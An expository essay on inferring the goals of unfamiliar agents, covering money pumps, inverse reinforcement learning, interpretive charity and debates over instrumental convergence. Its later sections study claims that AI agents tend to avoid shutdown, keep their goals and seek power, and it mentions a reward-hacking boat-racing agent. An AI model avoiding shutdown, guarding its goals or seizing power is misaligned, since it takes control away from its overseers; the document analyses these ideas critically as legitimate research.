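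This pressure favours consistency, which isn't obviously the same as favouring goals. Grace thinks the two usually go together, because an agent that becomes more consistent tends to still want most of what it wanted before. An agent that has no settled view on whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting some peculiar sequence of swaps. Settling also reduces waste, so the agent gets more of what it wants. A company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans similarly wastes effort, because each spends time undoing the others' work.

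Grace's reply seems right, but she presents these claims about reform as guesses and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The argument may not apply to an agent with nothing like preferences inside it, although its makers could still want to change it.

### Whether becoming consistent is worth the cost

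In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that advanced AI probably wouldn't avoid exploitation completely, because the drawbacks of complete protection outweigh its benefits.

One reason an agent might stay inconsistent is that the benefits of consistency are smaller than they look. An exploitable preference does no harm until someone exploits it or events happen to cause the same losses. A fraudster also has easier methods than a money pump, such as lying, making threats or using information the agent doesn't have, and these work even on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

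Nobody has found a pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity, the axiom about accepting small risks. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, even one in a trillion. This isn't a guaranteed loss, even if it seems excessive, because each penny buys a lower risk of disaster. Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the pump for completeness, and suspects it works if we only want to model how an AI behaves.

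Keeping a very large set of preferences consistent takes computation. Developers could use the same effort to make the system better at something else, such as finance, which might protect it from more losses. An agent may also have reason to resist becoming consistent. Suppose the agent in the money pump designs a successor without circular preferences by making it prefer A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original agent would consider a change for the worse because it prefers C to A. This is a problem for the first of Grace's three routes.

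Bales also points out that some successful organizations have never removed this kind of inconsistency. Consider a company board that votes on three plans:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's preferences run in a circle. Many boards still decide by majority vote even though companies compete fiercely, so either such circles rarely cost them much or voting has advantages that outweigh the cost.

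Bales ends up with the weaker claim that pressure to avoid losses will probably push advanced AI towards maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations it is likely to encounter and especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

### How rare consistent preferences are

David Manheim argues in *Most Minds are Irrational* that without the pressure of exploitation, agents would almost never be consistent. He imagines an agent that has a preference between every two items in a set, with each preference equally likely to go either way. A set of k items has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(k(k − 1)/2) possible patterns of preference. Each pattern without cycles corresponds to a ranking of the items from best to worst, and there are k! such rankings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

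| Items | Possible patterns | Patterns without circles | Share without circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

The result depends on what we count. Manheim points out that if we had started with rankings instead of separate preferences, no agent would have had circular preferences, by definition. There is no agreed way to count possible minds, and real minds don't form their preferences at random for each pair of items. A mind that gives each item a rough score and compares the scores will have few circular preferences, even if it was never punished for them.

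He also considers chess, where the goal is clear. If each position offers about 30 reasonable moves and only one is best, a player who picks among them at random has about a 1 in 10^59 chance of finding the best move 40 times in a row. But this example concerns how well a player pursues a goal rather than whether its preferences are consistent, since even a terrible player can have a perfectly consistent desire to win.

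The calculation is most useful as a baseline. Yamada's marmosets, described earlier, showed circular preferences less often than they would have if their preferences were random, especially when they were hungry, but they still showed some. We would expect roughly this result if the pressure to be consistent were partial, although the experiment can't show that losses from inconsistency were the cause.

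### What partial pressure lets an observer predict

The safest prediction is that a capable agent won't keep losing something it cares about in a situation it often meets, provided that the agent or its makers can notice and correct the problem. A probe that has crossed interstellar space on limited fuel probably won't cycle among three orbits until the fuel runs out. If an analyst saw it repeating a manoeuvre that used a lot of fuel, she should suspect that the manoeuvre has a purpose before concluding that the probe is irrational.

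The prediction is much weaker for rare situations. The probe might never have met a human spacecraft before, so past losses and its designers' tests may not have removed inconsistencies in how it responds to one.

The analyst also shouldn't assume that the probe can rank all its options. Suppose it seems to have no preference between studying Earth and studying Mars, and she wants it to choose Mars. If it is indifferent, a small inducement, such as a useful signal from a Mars orbiter, should be enough. If it instead has a preferential gap, meaning it can't rank the two, the inducement may make no difference. She might still be able to predict that it won't later accept a worse version of an offer it has turned down, but only if it remembers the offer and follows something like Thornley's rule.

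Even if she knew that the probe was completely consistent, she could not infer its goal or how it weighs risk. The three agents in the first section, who disagreed about whether to take a sure 40 units or gamble for 100, all satisfy the axioms, so no money pump would work on any of them. Pressure to avoid exploitation therefore gives neither the cautious agent nor the risk-seeking one a reason to change its choice.

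## Inferring an unfamiliar agent's goals from its behaviour

The analyst can't learn what the probe wants from its consistency, so the obvious alternative is to watch what it does. People do this with each other all the time. If a man runs towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, onlookers conclude that he wants to catch the bus. They have to combine what they see with an assumption about how he turns goals into behaviour, because without that assumption his running would fit any goal.

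### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system with a reward function, which formally states a goal by giving a value to each action in each situation. By trial and error, the system learns a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that earns as much reward as possible. Reward functions are hard to write. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that was supposed to race a boat in a computer game. It never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles.

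Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from behaviour to the reward function:

1. Observe the agent for long enough to estimate its policy, π.
2. Assume a planner, p, which is the process that turns the agent's reward function into a policy.
3. Find a reward function R for which p(R) = π, so that an agent with this goal and this planner would behave as the observed agent does.

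For example, a bus saves a commuter 20 minutes over walking. She takes it when the fare is £3 but walks when it is £5. If she always picks the best option, saving 20 minutes is worth between £3 and £5 to her. But if she wrongly believes that the bus saves 40 minutes, her choices imply that 20 minutes is worth only £1.50 to £2.50. The goal inferred from her behaviour therefore depends on how she is assumed to make choices.

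Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three planners that researchers most often assume. One always takes the best action, one follows the noisy-rationality formula, and one maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate also distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to understand an agent's motives, which requires finding its real goal, from using it to make a robot copy an expert, which requires only a reward function that makes the robot behave well.

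Some ambiguity remains even if the observer has the right planner. The unit of reward is arbitrary, like the unit of utility, but this is harmless. The observer may also never have seen the agent choose between two particular things, but can fix this by watching it in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a worse ambiguity, which more observation cannot remove.

### The agent that takes the left box

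Consider an agent that repeatedly faces two boxes and always takes the left one. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the agent | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the left box and plans well | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward |
| It wants to avoid the left box and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward |
| It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | takes the left box whatever the rewards |

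Armstrong and Mindermann prove that accounts of these three kinds exist for every agent. The account in which the agent plans well assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Shah used the same method to show that any behaviour maximizes something. The perverse account negates both the goal and the planner, so the predicted behaviour stays the same.

An agent with a fixed rule of taking the left box would take it even if its reward function assigned a million to the right one. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, so an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

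This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can give it one of the boxes, and the agent gains one unit from the box it wants and nothing from the other. If the helper gives it the left box with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q if the agent wanted the left box and q if it wanted the right. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which has an expected loss of half a unit whichever box the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, the agent could have a goal for which the helper loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper would.

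Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

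An observer who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she has by checking whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That is a good reason to examine the mechanism behind a choice, as Hausman recommends. But the observer would have to know which part of the mechanism represents the cards and which represents Bob, and in an alien machine that could be as hard to work out as the goal.

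### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

Scientists often choose among explanations by preferring the simplest, and a perverse planner looks like a needless complication. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't select the right account. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Here is their argument with invented lengths:

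1. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy is 1,000 bits long.
2. No account can be much shorter than that. Given a planner and a reward function, a short instruction of perhaps 10 bits applies one to the other and produces the policy. An account shorter than 990 bits would therefore give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits, which is impossible.
3. The fixed-rule account needs only the policy and a short instruction, perhaps 20 bits. The same goes for the account on which the agent wants exactly what it does. Both are at most 1,020 bits long, so they are within 30 bits of the simplest possible account.
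4. One more short instruction reverses the goal and the planner of any account, including the right one. The reversed account is about as simple and attributes the opposite goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right account of a human being is probably much longer than the 1,020 bits in this example. It has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify which choices count as mistakes, but behaviour alone doesn't settle that, and people themselves disagree about it. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

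Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last part, which they label a conjecture. A critic has objected that their reasoning would also undermine physics, because physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and a starting state, and someone could equally well propose no laws and count the whole history as the starting state. One reader replied that he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

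The objection seems right for some agents. If engineers built a machine by combining an explicit goal with a search for the best way to reach it, the shortest program for its behaviour may consist of just those two parts. The true account would then be slightly shorter than the fixed-rule account, which needs an extra instruction. An alien probe might be such a machine. But the reversed account would differ from the true one only by two minus signs, and the programming language would determine which of the two is shorter.

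Which account of the agent is shorter depends on the language it is written in. If the language's basic instruction is "pick the highest number", the account on which the agent wants the left box is shorter than the perverse one, on which it picks what it wants least. The perverse account is shorter if the basic instruction is "pick the lowest number", and engineers often write programs that minimize a quantity rather than maximize it. The observer can't determine from the agent's behaviour which language to use.

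Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their claim is false in some languages. A language could abbreviate the right account of human beings to a single 0 and make every other account extremely long. There is a limit to how much an account's length can differ between any two languages, but for some pairs that limit is as large as you like. Their argument therefore covers only languages in which the short instructions above are in fact short, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the proof, but it does little to support using simplicity to infer goals, because someone who chose a language that made human-like accounts short for that reason would already have assumed that the agent is human-like.

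Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the fixed-rule account remains among the simplest when the measure also counts a program's running time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex. An observer could meet that requirement by treating the agent as a rule-follower in half of all situations and a perfect planner in the other half, which is no more believable.

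### When a wrong goal leads to a wrong prediction

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict everything the agent will do and still not know what it wants. The result therefore limits our ability to attribute goals to an agent, but doesn't show that its behaviour is unpredictable.

Real observers have seen an agent in only some situations, and they often predict what it will do in others by attributing a goal to it. Suppose the left box has always held fuel and the right box water. The table shows what each account predicts after two changes.

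| Account | The fuel and water swap places | Someone also repairs any fault in its planning |
|---|---|---|
| It wants fuel and plans well | takes the right box | still takes the fuel |
| It wants to avoid fuel and plans perversely | takes the right box | takes the water |
| It wants nothing and always reaches left | takes the left box | could take either |

Swapping the contents would show whether the agent follows the fuel or the position. It wouldn't show whether the agent wants fuel or wants to avoid it but consistently chooses against its own goal, because both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the agent plans in the same way. Their predictions differ if the agent learns, gets advice, or receives better hardware. The explanations also differ on whether a gift of fuel would please the agent.

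A change in the environment can mislead even an observer who knows the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for the standard planners, an inferred goal is not guaranteed to give the right behaviour in an environment where actions have different effects. For example, if the fuel is always in the left-hand box, an agent that wants fuel makes the same choices as one that wants whatever is on the left, so the observer has no evidence about which box the agent will choose after the boxes are swapped.

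### How wrong the planner can be

The observer has to assume a planner and will probably get some of it wrong, so we need to know which mistakes seriously distort the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) answer this mathematically for the standard planners in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

Misjudging β, which sets how noisy choices are in the noisy-rationality formula, is one harmless mistake. The value of β depends on the unit of utility, so an observer who assumes that β is 1 when it is really 3 will overestimate every difference in utility by a factor of three but still put everything in the right order.

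This works only if the agent has the same β in every situation. If it is careful in choosing fuel but careless in choosing routes, an observer who assumes a single β will think it cares less about routes than it does. Skalse and Abate's longer paper shows that the formula tolerates more errors if the observer only needs to find the agent's best course of action. In each situation, the agent then has to take the best action most often and each of the others occasionally. The borrower described earlier, who picks the worse loan nine times out of ten, does not meet even this condition. The assumption that the agent always takes the best action tolerates no errors.

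A mistake about how much the agent discounts the future can be fatal, however small it is. Suppose a probe can fly directly to Earth or stop at Mars on the way, and it usually flies directly. The observer assumes that the probe values a reward one step later at 0.95 of its full value, when the true figure is 0.90. Under the observer's assumption, both of the goals in this table explain the probe's behaviour equally well:

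| Inferred goal | Direct flight | Reaching Mars | Mars to Earth | Mars route at 0.95 | Mars route at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Distorted | 10 | 95 | −92 | 7.6 | 12.2 |

At 0.95, the large reward for reaching Mars and the large penalty for leaving it almost cancel out. At 0.90, the penalty counts for less, so the Mars route is worth 12.2 and beats the direct flight. If the real probe had the distorted goal that the observer settles on, it would therefore choose the Mars route instead.

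Getting closer to the true discount rate doesn't remove the problem. If the true rate were 0.949, the observer could still find a distorted goal with the same effect, but the reward and the penalty would have to be in the thousands. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, where the goals rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount rate is wrong at all, they can't guarantee that the inferred goal will be less than 0.5 from the true one, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated goals.

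The same is true of mistakes about what the agent's actions do. A robot on slippery ground might slide diagonally on two thirds of its moves. A reward of 1 for any movement to the right would then have the same average as a reward of 2 for each diagonal slide to the right and −1 for each move straight to the right, so someone watching the robot there couldn't tell which goal it had. On dry ground, where it always goes straight, only the first goal would lead it to move right.

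These are worst-case results, and few observers would believe that a probe loves reaching Mars and hates leaving it. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out such goals in advance may avoid some of the failures, provided the true goal isn't among them. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred goal but that the errors shrink as the planner improves. A decent planner and some common sense about goals may therefore be enough for people. But published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely even after years of research, nobody has one for an alien probe, and common sense about which goals are bizarre comes from experience with people.

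### An alien who studies people

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a story about an alien anthropologist, also called Alice, who studies human beings. She notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. In her species, sincere statements are the public, emotional ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

She finds plenty of support. People praise strong emotion as authentic. They flatter the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they obey them, so their actions match their public statements. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she discounts the explanation as the kind of thing people say in private. If people stage an emotional public correction, she notices that it is contrived and concludes, correctly, that contrived public statements are insincere.

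Some of Armstrong's readers thought Alice could find out more by looking at behaviour. One said he would trade with aliens instead of talking to them, or watch how they spend their energy. Armstrong replied that an alien using this method on us might conclude that we don't want to be rich, because we pass up profitable trades that seem obvious to the alien. The reader answered that people may not have noticed those trades, just as an ant that likes sugar doesn't set off for a spill ten miles away. That seems right, but it means Alice needs another assumption about the planner, about what people notice.

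Another reader suggested testing Alice's theory on facts that people have a motive to lie about. This is better than asking them for their true preferences, although she would first need to know what motivates people to lie. A third reader rejected Armstrong's premise, saying that people sometimes use emotion to express things they would otherwise hold back. If humans can't agree on which of their own statements are sincere, it is hard to say exactly what Alice has got wrong, and she might even predict our behaviour better than we do.

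### Charity and the intentional stance

People usually agree about what other people want, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to humans too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that we didn't learn from observation alone. Philosophers had already proposed one, that the agent is largely rational.

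In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know at all. Suppose the speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter could work out what the sentence means if she knew that he believed it was raining, and she could work out what he believes if she knew what the sentence means, but she knows neither. Inferring a planner and a goal from one policy poses the same difficulty. Davidson solved it by fixing one of the unknowns. The interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

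Davidson thought interpreters had to assume that a creature is largely rational. In his view, if we can't find a mostly consistent pattern in what it says and does, we have no reason to think it has beliefs or desires at all. He compared preferences to lengths. We couldn't make sense of length if stick A were longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, and he thought transitivity plays a similar part in what it means to have preferences.

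Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, we calculate what its circuits will do. In the design stance, we work out what its program is designed to do. In the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. The intentional stance requires no knowledge of the circuits or the program, but it fails when the computer plays badly. For Dennett, an agent has beliefs and goals if this way of predicting it works, so an agent with goals has to be largely rational.

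He applies the idea to creatures on a distant planet, however different from us they are. If they evolved, he argues, selection should have given them mostly appropriate responses to common events in their environment, so we can start to predict their behaviour from their needs. Like other arguments from selection, this one is more useful for predicting the probe's builders than the probe itself.

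Evolution may not fix an agent's goals precisely either. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) points out that Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance. On his view, we also have to interpret what natural selection designed something for, which leaves some freedom in how we read the purposes of evolved creatures. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett complains that Dennett makes inferring thoughts from behaviour look like guesswork under very mild constraints. Bennett believes fairly definite principles can show which facts about behaviour support attributing which thoughts.

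Both views seem partly right in the box example. If the agent goes for the fuel whether it is on the left, on the right, behind a door or under a cover, "it wants fuel" explains all of these choices, while a fixed rule needs a new clause for each. This gives us a principled reason to prefer the goal as an explanation. But the perverse account explains the same choices, and we reject it only because we already assume that agents mostly do what serves their goals.

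### Objections from bad reasoners

Stephen Stich objected that we attribute beliefs and goals to people who reason badly. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), he imagines a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him 25 cents, and he hands back 11 instead of 13. Most people would say that he knows the price and what the customer gave him, but got the sum wrong. A perfectly rational boy with those beliefs would have given the right change, so an interpreter who insists on perfect rationality has to deny that the boy has those beliefs or invent a strange motive for cheating the customer of two cents.

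Stich thought that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves. For example, we recognize someone's mistake because we could have made it. If Stich is right, this method should become less reliable the less an agent resembles us, and we may have no good way to describe some alien states of mind.

Christopher Cherniak objected that nobody could be as rational as the strict version of charity demands. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false. With 138 independent beliefs, there are 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, combinations. Even a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the present age of the universe. People have far more than 138 beliefs, and an alien computer using this method would soon reach the same limit.

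In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak proposes a weaker condition. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that would serve those desires if its beliefs were true. The lemonade seller meets this condition because he charges for the lemonade and tries to give change. An agent that never did anything to serve its supposed desires would not meet it, and we would have no reason to attribute those desires to it.

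Defenders of charity can accept much of this. Davidson required only a mostly rational pattern, and Dennett falls back on the design stance when an agent makes mistakes. The evidence from animals also favours a weak condition. Yamada's marmosets showed some circular preferences, but few people would conclude that they didn't want the food.

### Minimal consistency or human-like weights

Minimal rationality rules out the perverse account of the left-box agent, because an agent that always did the opposite of what it wanted would never serve its goal. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, because the principle of charity applies only once we have decided that an agent has goals. Dennett would decide this by checking whether attributing a goal to the agent improves our predictions, which seems the best test available.

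Assuming more rationality than this makes it even harder to recognise an agent's mistakes. An interpreter who always prefers the account with the fewest mistakes will conclude that the agent wanted exactly what it did. On that account, a beginner who loses her queen at chess wanted to lose it. To avoid such conclusions, the interpreter also has to assume something about which goals are plausible.

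For other people, we can base that assumption on ourselves. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, which is that an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are related to each other and to the world much as her own are. This principle explains why we think the boy made an arithmetic error, and it would justify assuming that another person feels losses and delays roughly as we do. It works because people have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, and because they can correct us when we get them wrong.

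None of that applies to the probe. If the probe has goals, charity therefore gives the analyst a reason to expect minimal consistency from it, but no reason to expect human-like weights. The argument for charity is that we couldn't recognize beliefs and goals in an agent that never acted on them. But we could easily recognize goals in an agent that cared ten times less than we do about its own destruction, or that would wait a thousand years for a small gain.

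Suppose the probe burns fuel to keep away from three spacecraft, using a different manoeuvre each time. The analyst can reasonably infer that it keeps its distance for some purpose. She can't yet infer that it fears an attack, because it may be protecting its instruments from exhaust gases or obeying a rule against disturbing what it studies. If she could vary the danger and the amount of exhaust separately, she could see which one it responds to. To estimate how much it cares about either from how much fuel it burns, she would still need to know how much it values fuel and how heavily it discounts the future.

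## Predicting goals before any behaviour has been observed

Many forecasts concern agents that nobody has observed, such as extraterrestrial civilizations and machines that don't exist yet. A forecaster can't infer these agents' goals from their behaviour, so she has to ask what any agent would need, whatever it wanted. In an early attempt, the artificial intelligence pioneer Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways.

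Minsky expected any species that builds spaceships to think in terms of objects, causes, goals and plans. His first reason is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of features, so an animal that treated each scene as a whole would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from experience. It can avoid this with little effort by grouping features into objects. Goals also help it manage time, because an animal that can tell whether it is making progress can break a hard problem into easier ones.

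Minsky's second reason is that very simple ideas have few alternatives, so different minds will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the few thousand simplest possible computer programs. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky concluded that an evolving mind would find ordinary arithmetic long before it found any rival system.

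Minsky called these arguments very weak. He thought they might hold only for beings still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings, and he expected the second to fail for complicated ideas, which have many alternatives. Even if both arguments work, we can predict from them only that aliens will have goals, not which ones, since two civilizations that agree about arithmetic can still disagree about whether a probe is worth losing.

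James and Gregory Benford similarly suggest that the resources needed for interstellar communication may shape nearly every alien attempt at it. Even a civilization with self-replicating machines has a finite number of them, so it has to choose which tasks are worth doing. This supports the fairly safe prediction that a civilization won't use more resources on a signal than it needs to achieve everything it wants. But whether it sends a signal at all depends on how much it wants to be heard.

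### The premises of instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that we can predict more than this. Both were writing about advanced artificial intelligence. Their thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals (what they value for its own sake) would pursue many of the same means. The argument has four steps:

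1. The agent has final goals and takes effective means to them.
2. Its intelligence doesn't tell us what those goals are.
3. A few means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. They include survival, resources, better technology, clearer thinking and keeping the same final goals.
4. The agent is therefore likely to pursue those means.

A probe that wants to count craters and one that wants to compose music both need energy, and neither can pursue its goal if it is destroyed. An agent that wants more paperclips also has reason to keep that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if someone makes it want something else.

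The second step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a separate claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. An agent can understand an ethical argument without caring about it, just as a historian can explain a religion she doesn't follow. This is a reply to the objection that a machine better than humans at every kind of thinking would be better at ethics too, and so wouldn't want anything monstrous.

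The thesis is about which combinations are possible and doesn't imply that they are all equally likely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat an unknown agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, but he notes that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. The same may be true of an alien probe, since its builders presumably also made it for a purpose.

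Gallow also objects to the move from the third step to the fourth, because whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what it would have to give up. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same point with the example of robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

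Some people reply that acquiring resources and technology would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems right about some drawbacks, such as time away from an activity the agent loves. But a better engineer needs less energy and material for the same job, whatever she wants.

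It is also hard to say when a means "helps" with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and examines two kinds that philosophers have proposed. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, but we then have to say what we are comparing the action with. Suppose a probe's goal is to map Earth. It has no chance of succeeding if it does nothing, a 70% chance if it collects fuel first, and a 90% chance if it starts mapping now. Collecting fuel promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but sets it back compared with starting now.

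A fit-based account defines promotion by how closely the world matches what the agent wants. On this account, it is less clear that fuel promotes the goal of mapping Earth at all, because a full tank doesn't mean more of Earth has been mapped.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by comparing the expected utilities of the available options. But she then needs to know what the options are and what the agent would give up by choosing each one, and the thesis was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

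### A small decision tree

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a formal version of the argument in 2021. In a simple example of the idea, a probe can either shut itself down for good or stay active and then study Earth, mine an asteroid or go home. Only one of these four outcomes comes from shutting down. If we know nothing about the probe's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it stays active is 75%. If staying active could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

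In Turner's model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. For any reward function, the researchers consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one branch contains a copy of everything available on another, at least as many reassignments favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Turner's team concludes that agents tend to avoid being shut down, and conjectures that agents who care enough about the future tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

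In the tree above, the probe loses nothing by staying active. The next table adds a risk that someone captures the probe if it stays active. Capture has a utility of 0, and the utilities of the other four outcomes are drawn independently at random, between 0 and 1 for the first group of probes and between 0.9 and 1 for the second.

| Risk of capture | Chance of staying active, utilities from 0 to 1 | Chance of staying active, utilities from 0.9 to 1 |
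|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 71% | 27% |
| 10% | 68% | 0% |
| 33% | 50% | 0% |

A 10% risk makes little difference to the first group but leads every probe in the second group to shut down. A forecaster who knows nothing about the probe's goals doesn't know which group it belongs to.

The result also depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could keep dangerous machines from doing harm by telling them about it.

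Turner's defenders might reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that produced the original result. In the small tree, dividing "shut down" into ten kinds would cut the chance of staying active from 75% to about 23%, even though the probe itself would be unchanged.

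Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has. A probe that most wants to shut down will do so, even if most ways of reassigning its utilities would have kept it active. The reassignments matter only if the probe's designers could easily have given it different goals, and counting possible goals can't show whether that is true.

### What follows from ignorance about goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find out how much we can predict about an expected utility maximizer if we know almost nothing about its goals. He draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another or ruling out any set of preferences, except that the agent must care about something. He defines power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can bring about, and proves two results about choices between a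 more and a less powerful position:

- If the first position allows everything the second does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the first position improves on the second in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. Extra energy might do this if it raised the chance of success at anything the agent tried.

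With some idealization, these results cover several items on Bostrom's list. Survival and free information both seem only to add possibilities. A probe that survives can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed probe can do, and an agent can always ignore free information.

But real choices rarely fit either description, because most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed. Tarsney extends his definition to some of these cases, then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. To show this with four outcomes, he compares two positions. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it favour one outcome, giving that outcome a 1/2 chance and the other three a 1/6 chance each.

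| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please, with only one outcome it considers bad, wants protection against that outcome. An agent that is hard to please, with only one outcome it considers good, wants a better chance of getting it. Neither description specifies which outcome that is, so neither gives us a reason to expect the agent to prefer a particular outcome. To predict whether an agent will choose the protection or the better chance, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

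Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. Most expected utility maximizers would want such power, unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a lot by trying. He thinks it may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents have rivals and seeking power is risky.

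An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, each has the power to get any pizza. An agent has reason to take power from others when they want different things and won't give way. Thorstad adds that predicting a catastrophe requires a further claim about how much power an agent would seek and what it would sacrifice to get it. For example, most people want money, but fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly any try to rule the world.

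### How strong the bias is

Gallow finds a weaker bias because he lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to take time off to gather resources. On this approach, studying Earth after mining an asteroid is a different outcome from studying Earth without mining, so the extra fuel does not just add to the probe's original options. Gallow draws the strength of the agent's desire for each outcome independently at random, with the same average for every outcome.

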